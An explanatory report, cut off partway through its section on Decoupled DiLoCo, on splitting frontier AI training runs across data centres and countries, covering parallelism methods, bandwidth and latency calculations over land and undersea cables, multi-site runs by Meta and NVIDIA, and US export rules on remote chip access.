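# Training frontier AI models across borders: bandwidth, undersea cables and government leverage

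## What does it mean to train one AI model in several countries?

Developers create a large AI model through a training run, one long computation in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model until it predicts its training data well. A run usually lasts weeks or months. For a long time, each run took place in a single data centre, where short, very fast cables connect the chips. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, have since begun to spread single runs over several data centres, which do not have to be in the same country for the mathematics to work. If the data centres are on different continents, the chips exchange data through undersea cables during the run.

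Writers use the terms "distributed" and "decentralised" training inconsistently. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed" only for a training run that one organisation coordinates across distant sites, and "decentralised" only for a run on machines that a community contributes, with nobody in charge. But Epoch AI's engineering analysis, *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, and Transformer's news article, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, both use "decentralised" for runs that a single large company would control. The difference matters to governments because a company with ten sites has managers, bank accounts and a registered address, while a pool of volunteers may have none of these.

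### One training step

A model can be treated here as a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The largest models have trillions of them. The numbers start out close to random, and training changes them slightly in each repetition of a cycle called a step.

Each step begins with a batch of training data. For a language model that means text cut into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word; the Chinese developer DeepSeek used batches of up to 63 million tokens for its V3 model, according to Epoch AI. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a manual for training on many chips, divides the work on a single chip into three parts. In the forward pass the model predicts each next token in the batch, and the software measures the error. In the backward pass the software works back through the model and computes the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter, each entry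 giving how fast the error would grow if that parameter rose slightly. Then comes the update, which moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the error. If *w* stands for the parameters, *g* for the gradient and *η* for a small number that the engineers choose, the simplest update is

*w* (new) = *w* (old) − *η* × *g*.

Real runs use more elaborate rules, but these too need the gradient at every step.

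One chip could not finish such a run in a useful time, or even hold the model in memory, so engineers divide the work among many chips. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, gives the example of Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 chips. In data parallelism, the easiest division to picture, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then pool their gradients once per step. Each group can be a whole data centre.

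Suppose a site in Ohio and a site in Sweden hold identical copies, in which one particular parameter stands at 2.00. On its half of the batch, Ohio computes a gradient of 0.6 for that parameter; Sweden computes 0.2. The gradient for the whole batch is the average, 0.4, so with *η* at 0.1 both copies should move to 1.96. If the link between them carries nothing, Ohio moves to 1.94 and Sweden to 1.98. The developer now owns two slightly different models, each of which has learned from half the data, and the next pair of gradients will start from two different places. Synchronisation is the exchange that prevents this: the sites share their gradients, combine them and apply the same update. (Where one site is larger, it takes a larger share of the batch and its gradient counts for more in the average.)

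The size of each exchange depends on the model, because one number per parameter has to cross whether the site has processed a thousand tokens or thirty million. The training text can be in place before the run begins. The exchange is burdensome because it recurs at every step, and the chips stand idle until it finishes, except where engineers overlap some of the sending with the computing. Transformer describes chips that update each other several times a second, which fits the traffic among chips inside one building. Data-parallel sites exchange once per step, and a step in a very large run may last several seconds. Newer methods make the exchange even less frequent, at some risk to the quality of the model.

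### Bandwidth and latency

How long an exchange takes depends on the link's bandwidth and latency. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link carries per second, measured in gigabits (Gbps), terabits (1 Tbps = 1,000 Gbps) or petabits (1 Pbps = 1,000 Tbps). Latency is the time a signal needs to arrive. Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which Epoch AI converts to 5 microseconds per kilometre. A developer can buy more bandwidth by using more fibres, but cannot reduce latency below the minimum set by the length of the route.

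A model with 10 billion parameters is small by current standards. If each entry of its gradient takes up 16 bits, the full gradient is 160 gigabits. The following times are for sending it once over 6,000 km of fibre, roughly an Atlantic crossing.

| Bandwidth of the link | Time to push 160 gigabits into the fibre | Travel time over 6,000 km | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbps | 16 s | 0.03 s | about 16 s |
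| 1 Tbps | 0.16 s | 0.03 s | 0.19 s |
| 1 Pbps | 0.00016 s | 0.03 s | 0.03 s |

Sending the data takes nearly all the time on the slowest link, while distance accounts for nearly all of it on the fastest. For a model with a trillion parameters, the transfer times in the second column rise a hundredfold, to 1,600 seconds, 16 seconds and 0.016 seconds, but the distance delays in the third column stay the same. This is why growing models run into bandwidth limits first.

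The public internet is far too slow for training a frontier model across countries. Epoch AI calculates that a 10 Gbps business connection with a latency of 100 milliseconds can send the gradient of a model with at most 560 million parameters in one second. Large companies therefore connect their data centres with dedicated fibre.

### Four arrangements that look alike

A headline about a company "training abroad" or "using data centres in five countries" could refer to any of four arrangements. Only one of them, a single run spread over several countries like the one in Ohio and Sweden, needs the international link throughout.

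A developer can also do separate training runs in different countries, such as a large general model in one and a smaller specialised model in another. Each run synchronises within its own site. The sites exchange only data sets before training and finished weights afterwards, which requires little bandwidth. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, come to 16 terabits, which an ordinary 10 Gbps line can carry in under half an hour. Synchronising a single run of that size between sites would mean moving about as much data at every step.

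A company can also train a model at home and serve users abroad. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference, and the big cloud companies already offer it across borders. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, reports that Amazon's Bedrock service routes requests among several regions, Google's Vertex AI offers regional and global access points, and OpenAI lets eligible customers set a region for new projects. The network carries one copy of the model's weights to each serving site, and after that it carries only requests and answers.

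Writing about cables often fails to distinguish this arrangement from the first. In *Undersea Cables as a Layer of the AI Tech Stack*, published by CircleID, Charles Mok of Stanford University cites an estimate that up to 99% of intercontinental internet traffic passes through undersea cables, and infers that 99% of intercontinental AI traffic must do so too. The inference is fair for AI traffic that crosses an ocean, but it doesn't show how much of that traffic comes from training. Mok's examples include both synchronising parameters and balancing user requests.

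The last arrangement is to rent a foreign data centre for a whole training run. Chinese developers have the strongest reason to do this, since US rules bar the export of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. In November 2026 several of them were trying to reserve capacity abroad before Washington restricted remote access, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that rented foreign capacity will make up perhaps a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as reported in Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. One negotiation can cover more than one arrangement. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that the developer Moonshot asked a European operator for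 8,000 or more chips for inference and, separately, about capacity for training. A rented run needs only a modest connection to the site, because synchronisation happens entirely within it and the connection carries only data and instructions in and weights out.

### Crossing by land and crossing by sea

For a run of the first kind, the terrain between the sites matters more to the engineers than the border does. Paris and Frankfurt are connected by land, as are Toronto and Chicago, and every 1,000 km of fibre adds only 5 milliseconds of delay. A developer who needs more bandwidth on land can bury new cable along a motorway, which Epoch AI assumes costs about $53,000 per kilometre to install. The developer can also lease existing cable. Kryś and colleagues point to the large stock of "dark fibre" across the United States, which is cable that is already in the ground but carries no light.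 A run across the US–Canadian border is therefore much the same engineering problem as a run across two American states, and most of the differences are legal.

North America has no land route to Europe or Asia, so a training run that links it to either continent depends on undersea cables. Nobody can add fibres to a cable once it is on the seabed, and each cable has far less capacity than the fibre a developer could bury along a road.

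An undersea cable is a long, protected bundle of glass fibres. The fibres work in pairs, one for each direction, and the International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, notes that one cable can hold many pairs. Light fades as it travels through glass, so sealed amplifiers called repeaters boost the signal at intervals along the seabed. Equipment on shore powers them through the cable. Near the beach, the sea cable meets a land cable in an underground chamber, which VIAVI Solutions, a maker of network test equipment, calls the beach manhole. The land cable runs to the landing station, the building where the undersea system joins the land network. Terminal equipment in or near that building turns data into light and back again. SubTel Forum's *How Submarine Fiber-Optic Cables Work* also lists branching units, which let one cable serve more than two shores. Landing stations are seldom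 next to AI data centres, so a link between two continents normally needs land fibre at both ends.

### Why a developer might split a run

Electricity is the reason given most often for splitting training across sites. In mid-2025 Kryś and colleagues put the largest training runs at well above 100 megawatts, with projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much. When Epoch AI searched for American gas power plants with spare capacity, the best one had about 800 megawatts available. Grid operators take more than 55 months to process connection requests above 200 megawatts. Utilities also hesitate to build lines for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt, and prefer smaller contracts in several regions. Using several medium-sized sites can avoid these problems.

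The need for power is a reason to spread training over several sites, but a developer needs some other reason to spread it over several countries. Epoch AI's own design for a 10-gigawatt training run places all 23 sites in the eastern United States.

Local opposition could be one such push. About three-quarters of US voters in the 2026 midterm elections opposed a new data centre in their community, according to the Associated Press poll reported in WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. Voters favoured limits in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures on data centres decided by 20 November, according to a count by the election site Ballotpedia reported in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).

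Another reason to train across borders is to use chips already installed abroad. American companies have built data centres in Europe and Asia to comply with data-storage laws and to shorten the delay for customers there. A developer short of chips at home may want to borrow those machines, which already have power and permits. *GeoMesh* (2026) is a paper on pooling chips across regions for organisations that cannot get enough of them in any one data centre. Most of the chips abroad have paying users to serve, however, so borrowing them for training leaves less capacity for those users.

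*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) mentions that some valuable training data must stay in one location for legal reasons. Data parallelism suits that case well, because the records stay where they are and the sites exchange only gradients.

Governments may also want the machines in their own countries. Mok describes a trend towards "AI sovereignty", the wish to keep data, models and computing within national borders. Such a government can offer land, electricity or capital on the condition that the chips or the data stay in the country. A developer that accepts cannot move this computing capacity to its home country, and can use it in a larger training run only through a network link to its other sites.

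### Why a developer might keep it in one place

Every link between sites is one more thing that can fail during a run. Using several sites also makes it harder to schedule work and save progress, and it requires more permits. Sites in different countries often have different generations of chips, so the faster site finishes its share and waits for the slower one. Engineers can let the faster site run ahead, but it then works with out-of-date information. *GeoMesh* reports that this left a model with 11.7% worse perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, for the same amount of training data. A single campus can also use any training method that works across distant sites, as well as some that don't.

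Sources disagree about how much efficiency is lost when a training run is split across sites. Transformer infers from companies' demand for giant campuses that the loss must be substantial. Epoch AI calculates that training would take at most 5% longer in its design, but still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, because splitting a run adds complexity and permitting work. Epoch AI's account explains the demand for giant campuses without a large efficiency loss, but it relies on a calculation for a network that nobody has built.

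Security matters more when the training sites are in different countries. Under data parallelism, each site holds a complete copy of the weights, which may be the most valuable thing the company owns. Each added country is one more place where a thief could copy them or a government could seize them. A US export-control rule of January 2025 required licences for sending the weights of certain closed models abroad, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the control on weights in November 2026.

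The regulation that removed it, which took effect on 19 November 2026, also brought new limits on chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers anywhere in the world need a licence for advanced chips, wherever the chips are going, if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official rating of chip speed, across all the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the requirement also covers computing that someone else uses to train models for such companies.

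When a run is split across sites, the regulators add up the computing across "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share work and copy data as a unified whole. A Chinese developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold simply by dividing a run among several small, connected foreign sites. It is less clear whether sites that synchronise only occasionally would count as linked, and Morrison Foerster names the method of adding up computing as a key point for industry to raise in its comments on the rule.

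The same rule is milder for American developers. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying users with headquarters in the United States if the supplier reports the shipment. A US company could therefore still add a site in Malaysia to a training run at home. Its larger uncertainty is political. On 20 November 2026, the day after the rule took effect, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on US companies that build AI data centres in other countries. He had not yet discussed the idea with his staff, and he gave no rate, date or legal basis.

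## Which parts of training can be split over long distances, and how much bandwidth do they need?

A site in Malaysia can join a training run in Ohio only if the link between the two sites can carry the data their chips must exchange. With data parallelism, they exchange one gradient per step. A large run also divides its work in other ways, some of which produce traffic that no long-distance link could handle.

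### How a large run divides its work

A language model is a stack of layers, around a hundred in a large model. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, multiplies it by big tables of parameters and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways to split this work across many chips.

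Data parallelism, the method in the example of Ohio and Sweden, splits the batch, while pipeline parallelism splits the model's layers. Each group of chips, called a stage, holds a consecutive set of layers. Activations move from stage to stage in the forward pass, and gradients move back through the stages in the backward pass. If the whole batch went through in one piece, only one stage would be working at any moment, so engineers cut it into microbatches and feed them in one after another, which keeps most stages busy most of the time.

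Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside a layer across several chips. Each chip holds part of the same table of weights and computes part of the answer, and the chips must combine their parts before the next multiplication can begin. Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a routing mechanism picks a few of them for each token. This lets the model have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. Different chips hold different experts, so each token's activations have to travel to the chips with the chosen experts and back.

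| Method | What each group of chips holds | What the groups exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | A part of each multiplication | Partial results | After every one or two multiplications |
| Expert | Some experts from each layer | Activations, out and back | In every layer |
| Pipeline | Several consecutive layers | Activations forward, gradients back | For every microbatch, at each stage boundary |
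| Data | The whole model | The gradient | Once per step |

Large runs combine these methods. Epoch AI gives the example of Falcon-180B, which was trained as 64 copies, each split into 8 pipeline stages, with each stage spread over 8 chips by tensor parallelism, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. A developer with two sites has to choose which of these splits will span the link between them.

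### Why tensor and expert parallelism stay inside a site

Signal delay rules out tensor parallelism over long distances. Epoch AI's estimate uses a model with 120 layers and two multiplications per layer. If the chips exchange results after each multiplication, one forward and one backward pass involve 120 × 2 × 2 = 480 exchanges. These take about 4 milliseconds in total at 9 microseconds each, a plausible delay inside a cluster, but 14.4 seconds at 30 milliseconds each, the travel time over 6,000 km of fibre. Extra bandwidth would not shorten the wait, because each multiplication needs the result of the one before and the exchanges therefore have to happen in sequence.

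Expert parallelism has the same problem. Tokens must travel to the experts and back in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, so 120 such layers again require 480 trips. The traffic is also heavy and hard to plan, because the amount each chip receives depends on routing during the run.

*GeoPipe* (Dai, Yang et al., 2025) spread 64 of Huawei's Ascend chips over three sites, with links of 3.2 Tbps over 120 km. It kept tensor parallelism inside each eight-chip machine and sent only pipeline traffic between sites. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek et al., 2025) also rules out sequence parallelism, which divides long texts among chips and, like tensor parallelism, requires an exchange in every layer. That leaves only pipeline and data parallelism as candidates for a long link.

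### Meta's runs across buildings

The most detailed account of a production system comes from Meta. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building, and that since Llama 4 it has run training jobs on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings. Each building contains several zones, and the network is fastest within a zone. Meta keeps tensor, expert and context parallelism (its name for dividing long texts) within a zone, and uses pipeline parallelism between zones and data parallelism between buildings.

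With this layout, 11.3% of the run's traffic crosses between buildings. The share has to be low because the connections between buildings have less bandwidth than those inside. The oversubscription ratio measures this difference. At 1:8, the links between buildings can carry only an eighth of what the chips could send if they all sent at full speed. Meta's ratios ranged from about 1:3 to 1:8, and Li and colleagues still report high chip utilization and a stable network.

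The buildings in this run were close together, and the delay between them stayed below 85 microseconds for 99% of the traffic, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building. An Atlantic crossing takes about 30,000 microseconds. Meta's run therefore shows that data parallelism works over a narrower link at very large scale, but not whether it works over long distances. Meta expects power and cooling needs to push its future sites more than 200 km apart, with ratios of 1:8 or worse and delays of up to several milliseconds.

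To prepare for this, Li and colleagues built a testbed out of several clusters of Nvidia H100 chips. They could switch off up to 44 of the 48 connections between two clusters, which brought the ratio to 1:16. They could also route the signal through up to 500 km of spooled fibre to simulate distance between machines. The time for a single transfer rose linearly with distance, except in the largest group exchange they tried, 2 gigabytes among 16 chips, which needed manual tuning beyond 100 km.

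The 500 km results are for single transfers. Li and colleagues set the distance to 10 km when they trained a 40-billion-parameter model on the testbed to compare complete layouts. They considered only methods that leave the mathematics of training unchanged, which excludes DiLoCo and related methods, in which sites synchronise less often.

### Pipeline or data parallelism on the long link?

Meta's choice of data parallelism between buildings is not the best one for every model. With a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, Li and colleagues found little difference between data and pipeline parallelism on high-bandwidth links. Once the ratio passed 1:4, data parallelism was faster, and at 1:16, with 44 microbatches per step, it gave a 28% speedup over pipeline parallelism. With 22 microbatches the two were about equally fast, and with fewer than that pipeline parallelism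 was faster.

The number of microbatches matters because the pipeline has to use the long link for each one, while the gradient stays the same size.

The result reverses for mixture-of-experts models. Adding experts adds parameters, so the gradient grows, but the activations that pass between layers stay the same size. On the testbed, pipeline parallelism was faster for such a model once the ratio passed 1:4. At 1:16 with 128 experts, it gave a 49% speedup over data parallelism.

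Whether a pipeline sends less data than data parallelism depends partly on the number of microbatches in a training step. Chen and colleagues compare the number of entries in a model's gradient with the number of activations that cross a stage boundary when every copy of the model processes one microbatch. With 128 copies, the ratio is about 24 for Llama 3 405B, a dense model, and about 182 for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. These ratios imply that if each microbatch crosses the link once in each direction, a pipeline sends less when a step has fewer than about 24 microbatches for Llama or 182 for DeepSeek. Some pipeline schedules cross the link far more often. Meta's gives each stage several separate slices of the model, so every microbatch passes through the stages several times. A simulated step with the pipeline spread across buildings had hundreds of crossings.

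Chen and colleagues favour pipeline parallelism more generally. In their simulation of Llama 3 405B training at two sites, it was up to 3.05 times as fast as data parallelism over a 32 Gbps link. The advantage shrank as bandwidth increased and was negligible above roughly 8 Tbps. However, the simulation assumed that chips could compute while pipeline traffic was in transit but had to wait for all data-parallel traffic. Meta's software sends much of that traffic while the chips compute, which probably explains a good part of the disagreement.

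Pipeline parallelism still needs a reasonably fast connection. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (Zhang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model on a 200 Mbps connection between two cloud regions. A chip spends 50 milliseconds computing on a microbatch and then 1,200 milliseconds sending 30 megabytes of results, so it is idle about 96% of the time.

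A pipeline also offers some security in a run across borders, because each site holds only some of the layers. A thief or a government that copied the weights at one site would get an incomplete model. Dai and colleagues point out that a company could also keep the first and last layers, which handle the data directly, on its own premises and rent chips elsewhere for the layers in between.

### NVIDIA's test over 1,000 km

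NVIDIA trained over a much longer link than Meta did. In 2025 it reported training Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips, first with all of them in a Chicago data centre and then with half in Chicago and half about 1,000 km away in Ashburn, Virginia. The split run kept over 96% of the single-site speed. Its chips performed 49% of the calculations they theoretically could have, compared with 51% at the single site.

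The software kept traffic on the long link low by adding up gradients in three stages, a procedure called hierarchical all-reduce. The chips within each site first combine their gradients, so that each chip ends up with the site's total for one slice of the parameters. Each chip then exchanges its slice with a counterpart at the other site. Finally, the chips within each site share the finished slices. Only the exchange between counterparts uses the long link, and it amounts to one full gradient in each direction, however many chips the sites have. The software also split this exchange into chunks and sent them while the chips did other work.

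A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to Ashburn and back. Light needs only about 10 milliseconds to cover the 2,000 km round trip in fibre, so either the cable route was much longer than the distance on the map or the equipment added delay. Cable routes rarely run straight, so latency estimates based on map distances are usually too low.

The test is good evidence that data parallelism tolerates about 20 milliseconds of delay, but it doesn't show how little bandwidth would have been enough, because NVIDIA did not publish the bandwidth of the link. At 16 bits per entry, the gradient of a 340-billion-parameter model is about 5.4 terabits, which a high-bandwidth link could have moved quickly.

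### Calculating the bandwidth

For data parallelism between two sites, the bandwidth needed in each direction is

*bandwidth = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ time available for sending*.

For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 16 bits per gradient entry, each exchange moves 1 trillion × 16 bits = 16 terabits. With 10-second steps, sites that can send throughout the step need 16 ÷ 10 = 1.6 Tbps. If the chips stop computing during the exchange, and the developer accepts a delay of only 5% of the step, the sites have half a second and need 16 ÷ 0.5 = 32 Tbps. The 20-fold difference comes only from how much of the sending the software can overlap with computing.

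The number of chips does not appear in the formula, but it affects the length of the step. If a developer doubles the chips and keeps the batch the same size, each step takes about half as long, so the bandwidth needed doubles. Doubling the batch as well returns the step to its original length. This works only up to the critical batch size, beyond which extra text in a batch barely improves the gradient and most of the additional computing is wasted.

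Mixture-of-experts models need a lot of bandwidth between sites, for the reason Meta's results suggest. The sites have to exchange gradients for all the parameters, but the length of each step depends mainly on the smaller number used for each token, so the extra parameters add data to send without adding much time to send it.

### Why sending cannot fill the whole step

The 1.6 Tbps figure is an ideal, because for most of a training step there is no finished gradient to send. Each microbatch contributes to the gradient, so a layer's gradient is complete only after the last microbatch's backward pass through that layer. In Chen and colleagues' model of training, communication for a group of layers can therefore start only after the last microbatch's gradient for that group is ready.

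Chips can exchange some gradients and parameters while they compute. The backward pass starts from the last layer, and as Li and colleagues describe, Meta's software sends each layer's gradient as soon as it is complete, while the chips continue with earlier layers. At the start of the next step, the chips can begin computing with the first layers while updated parameters for later layers are still arriving. They have to wait for the first layer's exchange, however, because its gradient is finished last and its new parameters are needed first.

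The usable time is therefore roughly the backward pass of the last microbatch plus the forward pass of the first microbatch in the next step, which together take about as long as processing one microbatch. In a 10-second step with ten microbatches, that is 1 second, so the trillion-parameter model would need 16 Tbps to send its 16-terabit gradient. Sending a gradient after every microbatch would keep the link busy throughout the step, but it would need the same bandwidth because it would send 16 terabits ten times in 10 seconds.

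Even within this window, a real link can't run continuously at full capacity, and a developer has to leave a margin for retransmissions and for steps that finish early. To use the whole step for communication, the sites would have to start the next batch before the previous exchange finishes and apply its result late. That changes the mathematics of training, as DiLoCo and gradient compression also do in different ways.

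The table applies the formula to the example and to two versions of a larger model, without accounting for latency. The 72-trillion-parameter version is Epoch AI's. The 4-trillion-parameter version is a hypothetical dense model that uses the same number of parameters per token as Epoch AI's.

| Model | Data per exchange | Length of step | Sending fills the step | Sending takes 10% of the step | Sending takes 5% of the step |
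|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 16 Tb | 10 s | 1.6 Tbps | 16 Tbps | 32 Tbps |
| 4 trillion, dense | 64 Tb | 4.8 s | 13 Tbps | 133 Tbps | 267 Tbps |
| 72 trillion, mixture of experts | 1,152 Tb | 4.8 s | 240 Tbps | 2,400 Tbps | 4,800 Tbps |

### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

The largest model in the table would be trained in a 10-gigawatt run that Epoch AI designed for 23 sites in the eastern United States, using about 3.7 million chips for 100 days. It would have 72 trillion parameters and use 4 trillion of them for each token. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew at the time, has 2 trillion parameters in total.

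Epoch AI calculates the length of a training step from the critical batch size. It extrapolates from published experiments to estimate a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a run with 2,000 trillion training tokens. Such a run would take about 1.8 million steps, so each step would last about 4.8 seconds in a 100-day run.

The required bandwidth depends on the rule that synchronisation may take at most 5% as long as the computing. Epoch AI rounds the step up from 4.8 to 5 seconds, which allows 250 milliseconds. The sites form a ring with 4,800 km of fibre, which adds 24 milliseconds of travel time. Each link has to carry roughly one full gradient in each direction, which is 72 trillion × 16 bits, or about 1.15 petabits. At 6 Pbps this takes about 190 milliseconds, for a total of just under 220. Without the rounding, the limit would be 240 milliseconds and the minimum bandwidth about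 5.3 Pbps, so 6 Pbps leaves a small margin.

If sending could fill the entire step, the same exchange would need only 1.15 petabits ÷ 4.8 seconds, or about 240 Tbps. That is one twenty-fifth of the design's bandwidth. Epoch AI calls its own assumption pessimistic, since some overlap is possible in practice, and it had good reason not to economise. On land, the wide network is cheap:

- The 120 fibre pairs and their casing add $6,700 per kilometre to the $53,000 for burying them. Over 4,800 km that comes to roughly $290 million.
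- Each site needs about 240 optical switches at a little over $20,000 each. For 23 sites that is about $120 million.

The $410 million total is less than 1% of the $90 billion that Epoch AI estimates the data centres would cost to build, and the chips would cost another $150 billion or more. A developer on land has little reason to save on fibre when it is spending so much on machines that must not sit idle.

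The difference between 6 Pbps and 240 Tbps would decide whether the run was possible over undersea cables. Epoch AI gives the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, as 200 Tbps. If half of the 23 sites were in Europe, each transatlantic link would need 30 such cables under the current design (6 Pbps), or slightly more than one with perfect overlap (240 Tbps).

The design also deliberately takes the worst case by assuming that the whole run consists of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI expects that in practice much of the computing would go to producing synthetic training data and to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Generating text or attempts is the easiest part of training to move overseas, because it is inference, which a distant site can do on its own and send back only the results. For reinforcement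 learning, the site also needs updated weights from time to time. Sending it a new 16-terabit copy of a trillion-parameter model every ten minutes would take an average of 27 Gbps, about a sixtieth of the lowest figure for synchronising gradients in the example above.

### What the delay of an ocean crossing costs

Latency is a small problem for data parallelism. When two sites share the work of adding up the gradients, data has to cross the Atlantic and come back, which takes 2 × 30 = 60 milliseconds, or 0.6% of a 10-second step. Over a 10,000 km Pacific route, the round trip would take 100 milliseconds, or 1%.

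The effect is larger when there is little time for the exchange. If the ring in Epoch AI's design crossed the Atlantic and came back, the travel time would rise from 24 to 84 milliseconds. That would leave 156 of the 240 milliseconds for sending, so the minimum bandwidth would rise from 5.3 to 7.4 Pbps. If sending could take up the whole training step, crossing the Atlantic would add only about 1% to the bandwidth needed.

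Pipeline parallelism can also tolerate the latency of a transoceanic link if the stages are big enough. Chen and colleagues simulated Llama 3 405B and found that varying the latency from 4 to 128 milliseconds had little effect on speed. One stage needed about 109 milliseconds for the forward pass of a microbatch, so the chips usually had other microbatches to process while data was in transit. The simulation used pipeline schedules designed around the delay. Schedules written for a single site do worse because they make chips wait in a fixed order, and the waiting accumulates from one microbatch to the next.

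Real networks perform worse than these calculations predict. In simulations by Li and colleagues, latency greatly slowed data parallelism when 1,024 chips passed gradients around in a single ring, because each message was so small that the chips spent most of the exchange waiting. Adding up the gradients within each site first, as NVIDIA did, avoids running such rings across the long link.

Network cards can also limit bandwidth over long distances, because some can track only a limited amount of data that has been sent but not yet confirmed. Li and colleagues give the example of a card that allows 2 megabytes of such data per connection when it spreads traffic over several paths. This limits the connection to 16 Gbps at a delay of 1 millisecond, and would limit it to about 0.5 Gbps at 30 milliseconds, whatever the cable's capacity. Engineers can raise the total by opening many connections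 in parallel, as long as the cards and switches have enough memory to manage them.

Lost data is the complication that slows training the most, because the sender detects a loss only after a delay that grows with distance. Li and colleagues simulated a rise in latency from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond. With no packet loss, training steps took 7% longer with data parallelism between buildings and 10% longer with pipeline parallelism. When the network lost 0.02% of its packets, the increases were 30% and 93%. They suggest sending some redundant data over long links so that the receiver can reconstruct a missing packet without waiting for it to be resent, though this uses some extra bandwidth.

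## How far can newer methods reduce the bandwidth needed?

Ordinary data parallelism takes so much bandwidth because the sites exchange a full 16-bit gradient at every step. A developer can exchange less often or send fewer bits each time. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* adds a third option, which is to exchange with only some of the other sites in each round. All three change the mathematics of training, so the developer has to weigh the bandwidth saved against any loss in the finished model's quality.

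### DiLoCo: many steps between exchanges

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Sites train separately for many steps and then reconcile their models. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe one round of it:

1. All sites start from the same parameters, and each saves a copy of them.
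2. Each site trains on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, without any contact with the others. These are the local steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the saved copy. The result has one entry per parameter, like a gradient, and its name is the outer gradient.
4. The sites exchange their outer gradients and average them.
5. Each site applies the average to its saved copy as if it were an ordinary gradient. This is the outer update, and the next round starts from the result.

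The parameter started at 2.00 in both Ohio and Sweden. After 100 local steps, it is 1.70 in Ohio and 1.80 in Sweden, so the differences are 0.30 and 0.20, and their average, Δ, is 0.25. Subtracting Δ from 2.00 would give 1.75, the same value as averaging the two models.

DiLoCo's outer update normally does more than this. It uses momentum, a running total *v* of past movements, so that a parameter that keeps moving in one direction moves further. In the usual form, with the momentum setting of 0.9 that Charles and colleagues use and an outer learning rate *η*,

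*v* (new) = 0.9 × *v* (old) + Δ

*w* (new) = *w* (old) − *η* × (Δ + 0.9 × *v* (new)).

If *v* was 0.5 after the last round and *η* is 0.4, the new *v* is 0.70 and the parameter moves to about 1.65, further than either site had moved it. In the original DiLoCo experiments, momentum gave much better models than plain averaging. Charles and colleagues note that the outer gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, so support for the method comes more from experiments than from theory.

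With 100 local steps, the sites exchange a hundredth as much data as they would with data parallelism. Charles and colleagues mostly used 30. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original experiments used up to 500 local steps with little loss of performance.

### Streaming DiLoCo: sending while training continues

Plain DiLoCo leaves the link idle for most of a round, then sends all its data at once while the chips wait. For the trillion-parameter model with 10-second steps, a round of 100 steps lasts 1,000 seconds. If the developer accepts a 5% delay, the 16 terabits have to cross in 50 seconds, which requires 320 Gbps. The average bandwidth used over the whole round is only 16 Gbps.

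Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2025, brings peak bandwidth down towards the average. It splits the model into fragments and sends them at different times, so only a small part of the model crosses between sites at once. The chips keep training while a fragment is in transit, so each site has already changed its own copy when the version combined across sites arrives a few steps late. The site can replace its copy with the combined version or average the two. Averaging them equally helped in tests with two sites and delays of at least ten steps.

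This removes the limit described earlier, that sites can send an ordinary gradient only in the short time between finishing it and needing the result. It also makes latency almost irrelevant, because an Atlantic round trip of 60 milliseconds is far shorter than the delay of several steps that the method tolerates.

The sites still have to keep pace with one another, however. If one breaks down or runs slowly, the others wait for its fragment.

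### Decoupled DiLoCo: sites that never wait

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google DeepMind and Google Research, 2026) describes the third version, which removes that wait. Each "learner", a group of chips with its own copy of the model, trains continuously and never communicates with other learners in normal operation. It sends its progress to a central program, the synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips.

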